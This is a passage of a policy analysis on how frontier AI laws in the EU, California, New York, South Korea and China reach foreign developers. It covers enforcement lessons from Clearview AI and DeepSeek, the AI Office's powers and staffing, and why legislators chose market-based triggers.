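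The comparison with chemicals has limits. Physicists use enormous machines for pure science, so a project's size is a poor guide to whether it is scientific. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a much broader category that includes privately funded work. A company can also publish a discovery about training methods and use it in its next product, which makes the purpose of the research hard to classify.

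Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release, which may be the biggest obstacle to arguing that the Act covers unreleased models. If the exclusion means research on the model itself, it adds little to Article 2(8). But the words also describe a finished model used to help design its successor. On that reading, the Act would not apply to an unreleased model used only for AI research. Safety researchers worry most about this kind of internal use because such models might speed up AI development beyond human control.

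The arguments for coverage are therefore fairly strong if employees in the Union use an unreleased model for ordinary business, and weaker if they use it only for AI research. If nobody uses the model or its output in the Union, none of these arguments works.

SB 53 is much clearer, because its duties on internal use do not depend on the purpose of the work. It is uncertain, however, whether a California court would apply those duties to work that foreign developers do abroad.

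| Use of an unreleased model | AI Act's duties on models | SB 53's duty on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco company uses it only in California | Do not apply | Applies |
| San Francisco company also gives it to staff in Dublin for ordinary work | Arguably apply | Applies |
| Singapore company gives it to engineers in Paris only for AI research | Doubtful | Applies on its wording, but a court probably would not enforce it |
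| Singapore company uses it only in the Emirates | Do not apply | Applies on its wording, but a court probably would not enforce it |

If the AI Act does apply, the EU would require the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it, whereas California receives only a summary of a risk assessment. But the Singapore company could avoid the dispute by denying its Paris engineers access to the model, a much smaller loss than giving up its European customers.

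## Enforcement against developers abroad

A legislature can impose duties on the Singapore company, but to enforce them it needs something it can seize, block or withhold. Foreign courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines. The US Supreme Court stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

European data protection authorities have already run into this problem with two companies, Clearview AI and DeepSeek.

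### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet, including some of Europeans, so that police could identify people by their faces. It has no office in the EU, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies whose data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Several authorities found that Clearview had broken the regulation.

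Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the original order. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of the €95.7 million total.

Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no place of business and no customers in the EU. It called the Dutch decision unlawful, "devoid of due process" and unenforceable. So far, it seems to have been right that the decision is unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded by examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Personal liability could affect managers who want to visit Europe, even if their company does no business there.

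The British case was about whether the law applied at all. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 under the UK's version of the GDPR, and Clearview won its appeal to the First-tier Tribunal in October 2023. The tribunal accepted that the service was related to monitoring people in Britain, but Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, reasoning that a private company does not escape the law because it works for foreign governments. It sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal, leaving the fine uncollected more than three years after it was imposed.

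Enforcement worked better against domestic parties. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview. In the United States, Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies.

The AI Act would typically be easier to enforce against a foreign developer than the GDPR was against Clearview. The GDPR applied because Clearview monitored Europeans, and the company had no European sales to lose. A developer covered by a market-placement trigger supplies the European market, so it usually has revenue there that a regulator can threaten. An AI law triggered by harmful effects would much more often cover developers with no such revenue.

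### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, China, had European users. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

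DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. That stopped most new downloads, but people who had installed the app could reportedly still use it, and the website remained reachable from Italy. The order was addressed to DeepSeek and concerned data on servers in China, so Italian officials had no way to check whether the company complied.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with other regulators. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads in February 2025, and DeepSeek appointed a local representative, revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores in April. In Italy, where DeepSeek had denied operating, the competition authority accused it of not warning users clearly enough that the chatbot can invent facts. The authority closed that case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

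In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to decide whether to remove it. Both companies have European offices and far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does. App stores give a regulator some control over a foreign chatbot, but little over a developer that sells API access directly to software firms.

### What the AI Office can do from Brussels

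The AI Office's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures, and fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's supply, or to withdraw or recall the model. The office's first tool of choice, however, is informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

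Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the office could only engage with providers informally before August and can now "compel" them. How far it can compel a provider with no staff or property in the Union depends on which power it uses and how the provider supplies its model.

| Power | Provider sells online access from abroad | Provider has published the weights |
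|---|---|---|
| **Request information** | Depends on the provider's cooperation | Depends on the provider's cooperation |
| **Evaluate the model** | Office can test what any customer can use, but needs cooperation for more | Office can download the model and test it |
| **Restrict, withdraw or recall** | Provider can close European accounts; if it refuses, authorities need help from intermediaries | Provider can remove its own download page, but copies remain |
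| **Fine** | Courts can take money that European customers owe the provider | There may be nothing to collect if the model is free |

Evaluation depends least on the provider's cooperation. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If the Singapore company refused, the office could still open an ordinary account and test the released model for dangerous abilities. But it could not see how the company protects the weights in the Emirates, or test the model without the safeguards built into the customer version.

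If a provider ignores an order to withdraw its model, the office has to turn to someone else to act. EU product-safety law lets authorities order internet companies to restrict access to a website if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. The AI Act applies that law to AI systems, so authorities could probably use it to restrict access to the Singapore company's chatbot. It is much less clear whether they could use it against a model sold through an API, and a customer could get around the block with a virtual private network.

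Fines are easier to collect than Clearview's record suggests, at least from a provider that keeps selling in Europe. Courts in EU member states enforce the Commission's fining decisions. If the Singapore company refused to pay $60 million, those courts could order its business customers in Milan and Lyon to pay their subscription fees to the Commission until they had covered the debt. The company could stop this by leaving Europe, but on the earlier figures for complying everywhere, it would lose $70 million a year. It would therefore do better to pay a single $60 million fine and stay. A provider that makes €2 million a year in Europe would have little reason to do the same.

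A company that leaves the European market still owes the fine, and the debt would make it risky for the company to open a European office, buy a European firm or keep money in a European bank.

An office in the Union also gives investigators premises to inspect. Sorainen (2026) describes an unannounced inspection of the Chinese online shop Temu in Ireland in December 2025, under EU rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, but Mondaq does not list inspections among the Office's powers over models.

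### The first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. His firm represents model providers, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Virkkunen discussed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

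One group of requests concerned safety and security. The AI Office asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the office had already been in close contact with them.

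The other group of requests concerned copyright policies and training-data summaries. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 companies received these. However, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who gave that figure for both groups together, covering companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen's later breakdown of about 10 companies for security and about 20 for copyright and training data, so more than 30 is probably the total. The figure of about 20 also fits an early August count in AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), although that count is of models, not companies.

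It is unclear what happens to a company that does not reply. Mondaq writes that the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request, whereas Euractiv writes that the Commission must send a second request first. According to Mätzler, each letter was headed "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not give a misleading answer. The AI Office will probably ask twice before it fines a company for not replying.

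### Did Chinese developers receive them?

The Commission at first would not identify the recipients or their countries (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said these were only simple requests and that dialogue with every company was continuing (TecnoAndroid, *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). In October Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Rhein-Zeitung, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). She did not name the Chinese companies, and the Commission does not appear to have said whether they answered.

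Chinese law may discourage Chinese developers from fully answering the AI Office's requests. Under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, companies need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. If the AI Office counts as such a body, the EU could fine a developer in Hangzhou for withholding its security records, and China could penalize it for sending them without approval. The developer could still publish a summary of its training data, since the summary only has to describe the data.

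Outsiders cannot easily check whether Chinese developers have appointed authorised representatives, because the Act does not require a public register of them. Mätzler writes that the requests show the AI Office expects providers to have appointed one. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, may not need to, because publishing a model's weights under a permissive licence can exempt a provider from the rule unless the model has systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, a short piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary apply even to open models, so DeepSeek could have to give the Commission those documents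 without having to appoint a representative in Europe.

Having a representative makes a provider easier to contact but not easier to fine, because the Act imposes fines for breaches of the model rules on the provider itself. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court similarly held that a claimant could not sue a GDPR representative for the foreign company's breaches.

No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice in August 2025. The AI Office can check signatories against the commitments they agreed to, but it has to work out for itself whether other providers comply by other means.

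### Thirty-odd companies and about as many staff

Enforcement depends on how many staff the AI Office has. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Other counts are close. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports 40 people working on safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 in the evaluation unit. The 34-person compliance team has roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

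Uncooperative foreign developers take up more of the office's time than cooperative ones. A provider that cooperates writes the documentation, gives evaluators access and explains its tests. If it refuses, officials have to build a case from what they can find out themselves. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would be sensible on safety grounds, but a small foreign developer with no European staff could then ignore the rules for a long time before the office got to it.

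The office can appoint independent experts to evaluate models, and a scientific panel of 60 experts supports it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. Both could be especially useful against developers abroad. An engineer in the Emirates can tell the office about things its inspectors cannot go there to see. The software firm in Milan already has a contract with the Singapore company and may know how its model behaves.

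### Penalties from California and New York

California's Attorney General could collect penalties from a Chinese developer only if SB 53 covered that developer. The statute sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek-V3 used about one-thirtieth of that. Newer Chinese models may be much larger, but developers do not always publish the figures. The penalties also apply only to large developers, defined by a revenue threshold of $500 million. Alibaba easily exceeds it, but a laboratory that gives away its models might not.

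Suppose a large developer in Shanghai sells API access to Californians and has never published a safety framework. The Attorney General would sue in California and send the papers through China's Ministry of Justice, under a treaty on serving documents abroad. The treaty covers only civil and commercial matters, and China could object that California's demand for a penalty is neither. If the developer were served but did not appear, the court could enter a default judgment of up to $1 million per violation.

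The Attorney General could then take the developer's property in California, including fees that Californian customers owed it. Other American states might help, but under *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) they do not have to enforce each other's penal judgments, and a penalty owed to the state appears to be one. Chinese courts would be very unlikely to help. They have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but in private disputes about money.

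Developers in China differ in how much they have to lose in the United States. Alibaba has data centres in California and Virginia and shares traded in New York, so it would surely pay a $1 million penalty to avoid legal trouble there. A Shanghai company with a few hundred Californian subscribers could give up those customers instead. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to take a model off the market, so California has less leverage than the EU over a developer that refuses to pay.

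No Chinese developer appears to have published a framework under California's SB 53. Some Chinese organisations have written comparable documents voluntarily. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks in July 2025, before California passed SB 53.

New York's Attorney General will have much the same difficulty from January 2027, although it will help that many foreign companies keep dollar accounts at banks in the state. In *Motorola v. Standard Chartered* (2014), New York's highest court limited that advantage by holding that an order served on a bank's New York branch does not freeze accounts at its branches abroad. The RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement listing their owners and contacts, which will help the state identify whom to pursue, but a developer that ignores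 the rest of the Act will presumably not file one.

### Pressure from other governments

American developers are the easiest for the EU to fine, because they have offices, staff and billions of euros of revenue in Europe, but their government objects to such fines. Soares reports that after the EU announced a fine of €890 million on Google in 2026 under its Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

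That was not the first such threat. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December his trade representative named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital legislation, from entering the United States.

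These disputes concerned competition and online content, and the Commission has not yet announced a fine on a model provider under the AI Act. But a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring the same response, and tariffs would fall on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The threats have not stopped the Commission from fining Google, but they may still affect the size or timing of fines. Before its enforcement powers began, SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", which suggests they thought it might hesitate.

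The EU can collect fines from American companies but would face some political backlash, while a fine on a Chinese laboratory with no European assets might provoke less retaliation and bring in nothing. If the Commission fined only the companies that pay, American officials would have a better argument that the Act discriminates against American companies. The requests to Chinese developers help answer that complaint, provided the Commission follows them up.

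### Weights already in circulation

An order to withdraw a model assumes that its provider still controls it, which is no longer true once people have downloaded the weights.

DeepSeek shows why this matters more for safety rules than for privacy rules. When Italy issued its order in January 2025, the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model were already public, and American cloud companies were starting to offer the model on their own servers. People in Italy could use these copies of R1 without sending data to China, which came close to resolving the Italian authority's privacy complaint. If the complaint had been that R1 could help someone design a biological weapon, each of those copies would have been a problem.

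The AI Office would then have to turn to companies it can reach. It could ask websites that host models to take the files down, and cloud companies to stop offering them. European firms that sell products built on the model would be even easier to reach, since they have offices and assets in Europe. These measures would remove the model from most commercial use in Europe within weeks. They would have little effect on someone who already has the files and enough chips to run them, and who wants to keep that use secret.

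## Does reach explain why legislators chose the market trigger?

The table compares the frontier laws described so far. It also shows whether developers train frontier models in each jurisdiction and whether its government controls compute, because both facts matter for the reach explanation.

| Law | Connecting factor | First main duty | Frontier training there | Control of compute | Covers the Singapore company? |
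|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act (duties on models)** | Placing the model on the Union market | Notify the Commission before the run, though this is disputed for a first release | A little | Little at EU level | Yes, if it supplies Europeans |
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | None stated | Publish a safety protocol before training | Many developers, but much of their training is in other states | Data centres in California | Yes, on its wording |
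| **SB 53** | None stated | Publish a safety framework around the start of training | As above | As above | Yes for models it sells to Californians, otherwise doubtful |
| **RAISE Act** | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish a safety framework once the model has a link with New York | Little known | Data centres in New York | Yes, once it sells to New Yorkers |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Stated only for the disclosure statement | Publish a safety framework | Little known | Data centres in Illinois | Probably, if it sells there |
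| **Executive Order 14110 (revoked)** | None stated, but its legal basis probably required a tie to the US | Report before and during training | Yes | Yes, more than anywhere else | Probably not |

Only the AI Act has a pure market trigger. New York accepts sales as one of several links to the state, and Californian courts may come to require sales or something similar, but neither legislature chose the market over other links. Of these laws, then, only the AI Act could support the claim that legislators prefer market triggers.

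The table slightly simplifies the EU's control of compute. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands considerable power over the supply chain. But the Dutch government licenses exports of those machines, so the EU institutions that wrote the AI Act could not have used those export licences to enforce it.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4(1) applies it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* points out that this provision does not seem to require anyone to place an AI system on the Korean market. If the Singapore company licensed its model to a hedge fund in Singapore that trades Korean shares, the model might affect the Korean market even though the company has no Korean customers.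 South Korea therefore uses an effects test, which is wider than a market trigger.

The Act covers businesses that develop and provide AI systems or offer products that use them, so it probably doesn't cover a developer that only uses its model internally. Covered businesses must assess and reduce risks throughout a powerful system's lifecycle and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold for such systems as 10^26 FLOP. Digital Today reports that the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have the potential to affect people's fundamental rights broadly and seriously.

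A foreign company with no Korean office may also need a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration, one way to meet the test is total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, and the Singapore company earns three times that. South Korea's rule covers foreign companies very broadly but gives them little financial reason to obey it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the government has deferred fines for at least a year. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could be fined $60 million.

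China's internet regulator and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there are exempt. A developer could train a model in Shanghai and sell it only in Jakarta without being subject to the measures.

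As in the AI Act, some duties concern work done before release. A provider must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources and write clear rules for people who label data. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against it, which probably means blocking it. China can therefore keep foreign developers out of its market without their cooperation.

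The Chinese measures are an imperfect comparison because they mainly regulate content. They require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", for example, and have no compute threshold.

### What legislators gave as their reasons

If legislators chose market triggers to reach foreign developers, they would probably have said so at some point. EU legislators did, although reach was not their main reason.

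The Commission's proposal of April 2021, which the Council of the EU (2021) circulated for comment, already covered providers in third countries. The reasons stated in recital 10 were to ensure a level playing field and to protect individuals' rights effectively (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)206*). After three years of negotiation, this wording became recital 21 of the Act almost unchanged (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 21 Application to providers and deployers*).

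Both reasons require the law to cover foreign providers. A European company would be at a disadvantage if its foreign competitors could avoid the cost of compliance, and a person in Lyon needs the same protection whoever made the system. But these are mostly reasons not to exempt foreign sellers from a law about sales, and they do not explain why the Commission based the law on sales.

Recital 11 of the proposal is better evidence that reach mattered. In it, the Commission justified the rule on output used in the Union partly as a way "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", and recital 22 of the Act kept this reason. The drafters had found a gap in the market trigger's reach and used the output rule to fill it. However, legislators did not extend that rule to general-purpose models when they added the chapter on those models, which is hard to explain if their main aim was to reach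 the models' developers.

The main purpose stated in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* was economic, namely the proper functioning of the internal market. Some member states were considering their own AI rules, and the Commission feared that different national rules would make it harder to sell AI products across borders. The memorandum lists four specific objectives, none of which is about foreign developers: safe and lawful AI systems on the Union market, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement, and a single market without fragmentation.

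The European Commission argued that acting together would help the Union shape global rules, and its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) presented the law as a way for Europe to play "a leading role globally". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel had called for a "GDPR for AI" in 2019. These statements concern influence on other countries' rules and companies' worldwide practices. A legislator could want that influence and still choose the market trigger for some reason other than binding a developer in the Emirates.

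The European Commission's impact assessment is more useful on timing. The Commission complained that, outside product-safety law, nobody had a binding duty to test AI systems before placing them on the market. Data protection and consumer law relied mainly on enforcement after the event, so a harmful system could violate many people's rights before an authority acted. The Commission also noted that AI providers may be best placed to prevent some risks early in development. These points support early duties on developers, but they apply equally to developers inside and outside the EU.

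Legislators addressed reach again in recital 106, on copyright and training abroad, but there they dealt with only one duty and assumed that the law already covered the provider.

The American record contains less about reach. Wiener wanted SB 1047 to cover developers outside California mainly so that local ones would gain nothing by leaving. The experts Newsom convened after he vetoed the bill published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It considered whether a law should select developers and models by the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's abilities or its effects in use. Any of those tests would work the same way for a company in San Francisco and one in Singapore. New York's sponsors did not explain the territorial clause they added to RAISE.

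Article 4 makes it obvious that South Korea wanted its Act to reach foreign developers, but the Act's statement of purpose does not. In the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the aims are to protect rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the Act's articles (2026) has 17 on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. Foreign developers do not seem to have been the legislators' main concern.

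### Do importers choose market triggers?

Places that import most of their frontier models should favour market triggers most, because a training-location trigger would miss nearly all the developers they worry about. The EU fits this prediction well. It has a few developers of its own, such as Mistral, but Europeans mostly use foreign models.

Reach explains the other importers' choices less well. South Korea chose an effects test instead of a market trigger. New York gets most of its models from companies in California, but sales are only one of the three links to the state that RAISE lists, and the clause listing them narrowed the original bill.

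China has some of the world's leading developers, and American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots there. Yet China still chose the public market as the trigger for its rules. A market trigger can therefore appeal to a state that does not depend on imported models.

California, by contrast, is home to several frontier developers and has no market trigger, which is roughly what the reach explanation predicts. But its law, SB 53, has no training-location trigger either. It requires no specific link to the state at all, so it is weak evidence about which link California preferred.

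### Do states with training or compute act earlier?

A state that hosts training or controls chips can regulate a developer before the developer sells anything. If reach explains why legislators chose the market trigger, such states should impose duties earlier than states that can regulate a developer only once it enters their market.

Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 support this, since both came from places with some control over compute and both imposed duties before training.

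China's 2023 measures count against the idea that legislators chose the market trigger for its reach. Chinese authorities could require a company in Hangzhou to notify them before a large training run, and could inspect the data centre during the run. The measures instead begin to apply when a company offers a service to the public.

China also moved towards this approach deliberately. The April 2023 draft applied to both developing and using generative AI products to serve the public. The final text dropped the reference to development and added the exemption for research and internal use, which Han Kun (2023) stresses when describing the new scope. PwC's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services implemented* (2023) reports that the final version reflected feedback on the draft and showed support for innovation.

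China's example is limited evidence for two reasons. First, its separate ethics review rules, also from 2023, require expert review of some research on algorithms that could sway public opinion, so Chinese law does cover some development. Second, Chinese officials can influence domestic companies without relying on a published rule. If they do so often, the published rules are poor evidence of when China intervenes.

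The EU departs from this prediction in the opposite direction. It hosts little frontier training and controls little compute, but the AI Act has one of the earliest duties in the table. California has far more developers than the EU, but its current law doesn't require them to give notice of a training run.

### What happens when control of compute changes?

If a government's control of compute determined when developers' duties apply, the timing of those duties should shift as that control changes. The United States did not follow this pattern in January 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within days of the AI Diffusion rule, which removed the main federal duty on developers at the training stage just when the government was claiming more power over chips than ever. The obvious cause was the change of president.

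Duties that applied before training also disappeared from state legislation without any relevant change in compute. SB 53 omitted the one in SB 1047, and New York's legislature removed another from RAISE within months. China narrowed the scope of its measures in about three months.

A larger change might still have an effect. For example, if developers found a way to train frontier models on ordinary chips, the US government would lose much of its leverage and might rely more on sales. Nothing of that size has happened yet, so the prediction has not had a fair test in that direction.

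### Product law and the internal market

The most convincing rival explanation for the AI Act's market trigger is that the drafters adapted EU product-safety law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* traces the draft to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Under that system, a manufacturer must design a toy to be safe, test it and document the results before placing it on the market. The same rules apply whether the factory is in Bavaria or Shenzhen.

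Product law explains more about the AI Act than reach does. It explains the market trigger, because product law applies to goods placed on the Union market, and the early duties, because product law expects the manufacturer to do most of the work before the sale. Academics at the University of Aberdeen observed in their response to the proposal that its scope clause emphasised the final stages of development. The trigger does fall at that point, but the work that product law requires comes earlier.

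After the 2021 proposal, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to a law that already used placing on the market as the trigger for AI systems. Reusing that trigger was the easiest course, and some legislators may never have compared it with one based on training location.

The EU's treaties also favoured a market trigger. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve the internal market, but does not give it a general power to regulate business. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising partly because some of its bans did nothing to help trade. A law about what companies may sell across the Union fits easily within Article 114.

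However, Article 114 did not require a market trigger. The EU could probably have harmonised national rules on training too, because differences between them could distort competition between French and German developers. Recital 1 of the proposal mentions the "development, marketing and use" of AI.

These explanations are largely specific to Europe and cannot explain why China based its measures on public services or why New York listed three links. South Korea might have copied the EU, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted in 2022 that other countries would adopt some EU-inspired rules. But ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* argues that the Korean Act differs substantially from the European model, and the Act's effects test is certainly different.

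### Research, visibility, use and industry

A market trigger also excludes research, since a university that trains a model and never supplies it has placed nothing on the market. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act expressly exempt research, but neither was in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Legislators added these exemptions after the market trigger was in the text, so they are better evidence of what legislators wanted to exclude than of why they chose the trigger. Protecting research is a stronger explanation for China's choice, because its final measures put the public-service trigger and the research exemption in the same article.

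Release is also easier to see than training. A regulator can find a chatbot's website or price list without help, but usually learns about a training run only from the developer or a cloud company. Getty, for example, had trouble proving where Stability trained its model. Visibility is a good practical reason for a market trigger, but it does not appear in the recitals on the AI Act's scope. Legislators were also evidently willing to write rules about facts that are hard to observe, since they defined models with systemic risk largely by training compute, which outsiders often cannot check.

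Legislators may also have chosen the market trigger because the danger of AI depends on how people use it. The same image-recognition software might be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital. The Commission presented its 2021 proposal as addressing the risks of specific uses, and Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. This explanation fits most of the AI Act, but not the chapter on models, which presumes systemic risk from training compute before anyone knows how customers will use the model. It also barely accounts for harm from unreleased models, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

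Industry pressure best explains why some duties now apply later or are lighter. Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulating companies before they sell a product, and SB 53 dropped most of the duties that SB 1047 imposed before training. South Korea's government deferred fines amid concern that the Act would hold back the country's AI industry. But companies sometimes want a law to cover more developers. A French developer that must comply with the AI Act has good reason to want its Singaporean competitor covered too. The Commission's wish for a level playing field may therefore reflect the interests of European companies as well as concern about foreign ones.

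A simpler possible explanation for both the EU and China is that legislators wanted to protect people in their own territory and did not much care where the developer was. Recital 10's reference to protecting individuals across the Union supports this. Neither the AI Act's duties on models nor the 2023 measures seem to cover a developer that sells only abroad. This also supports the explanation, since a legislature concerned with its own residents would have little reason to cover such a developer.

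### A market trigger does not settle when duties fall

Even if reach fully explained the choice of a market trigger, it would not explain why a duty applies at release. A law with a market trigger can impose duties before training, as the AI Act partly does. A legislature can decide separately what brings a developer under the law and when the developer's duties apply. The claim that legislators attach duties "to the market rather than to training" combines these two decisions.

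The wish to reach foreign developers doesn't fully explain the connecting factor either. It can explain why the EU included sales, but not why it left out training. A legislature that wanted to cover as many developers as possible would accept either sales or training as a link, as New York did. The AI Act's trigger misses a company that trains in Spain and sells only in Asia, although EU authorities could easily visit its data centre.

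The best reply is that the two choices are legally separate but linked in practice, because a regulator has little power over a developer that has not yet entered its market. If the Singapore company ignores a duty in March and starts selling in Europe in September, the AI Office has no European revenue to threaten until then. Legislators who rely on a market trigger might sensibly make most duties apply at release, when regulators can enforce them.

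The reply has some force when a duty is expensive and the developer may never enter the market. Suppose a law, unlike the AI Act, made developers pause a run for a week of safety tests. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a week costs about $34 million. If the company is certain to sell in Europe and expects the maximum fine of $60 million for disobeying, it should pause. If it thinks it has only an even chance of ever selling there, the expected fine is $30 million, and it saves money by continuing the run.

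The argument is much less persuasive for duties that take little effort. Notifying the Commission of a training run is easy, so a developer with even a small chance of a European launch should do it. Enforcement after release also works reasonably well for record-keeping duties. It works badly for security duties, because a fine after release cannot recover weights stolen before it.

The reply also applies mainly to newcomers, and most developers able to afford a frontier training run already sell earlier models. A company that already sells one model in Europe has customers and revenue there while it trains the next, which would give the AI Office practical leverage over it. The legal dispute about duties before release would remain.

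Legislators do not seem to have accepted the reply consistently. The EU wrote early duties into a law with a market trigger, even though they are hard to enforce against a newcomer.

### How much can so few cases show?

Including South Korea's and China's, there are eight measures to compare. Newsom vetoed one and Trump revoked another. The remaining six are not fully independent, because New York took much of its text from California and Illinois borrowed New York's wording. South Korea's compute threshold also matches the one in Executive Order 14110, although that does not prove copying. A more realistic count is four separate approaches: European, American, Korean and Chinese.

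Four approaches are too few to tell these explanations apart. The EU imports most of its frontier models, has a long tradition of product-safety law and relies on a treaty power over its internal market. Each of these facts would be a reason to expect a market trigger, so the AI Act's use of one does not show which mattered most. Looking only at places that have acted also introduces bias, because a country that wanted to reach foreign developers but thought it could not enforce a law against them may never have passed one.

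A frontier law in the Emirates would be a better test, because foreign developers train models there and the country has far fewer customers than the EU. A legislature that mainly wanted to reach the Singapore company would attach duties to the data centre, where it could enforce them before and during the training run. If it instead covered only models sold to people in the Emirates, the wish for reach would be a poor explanation of its choice.
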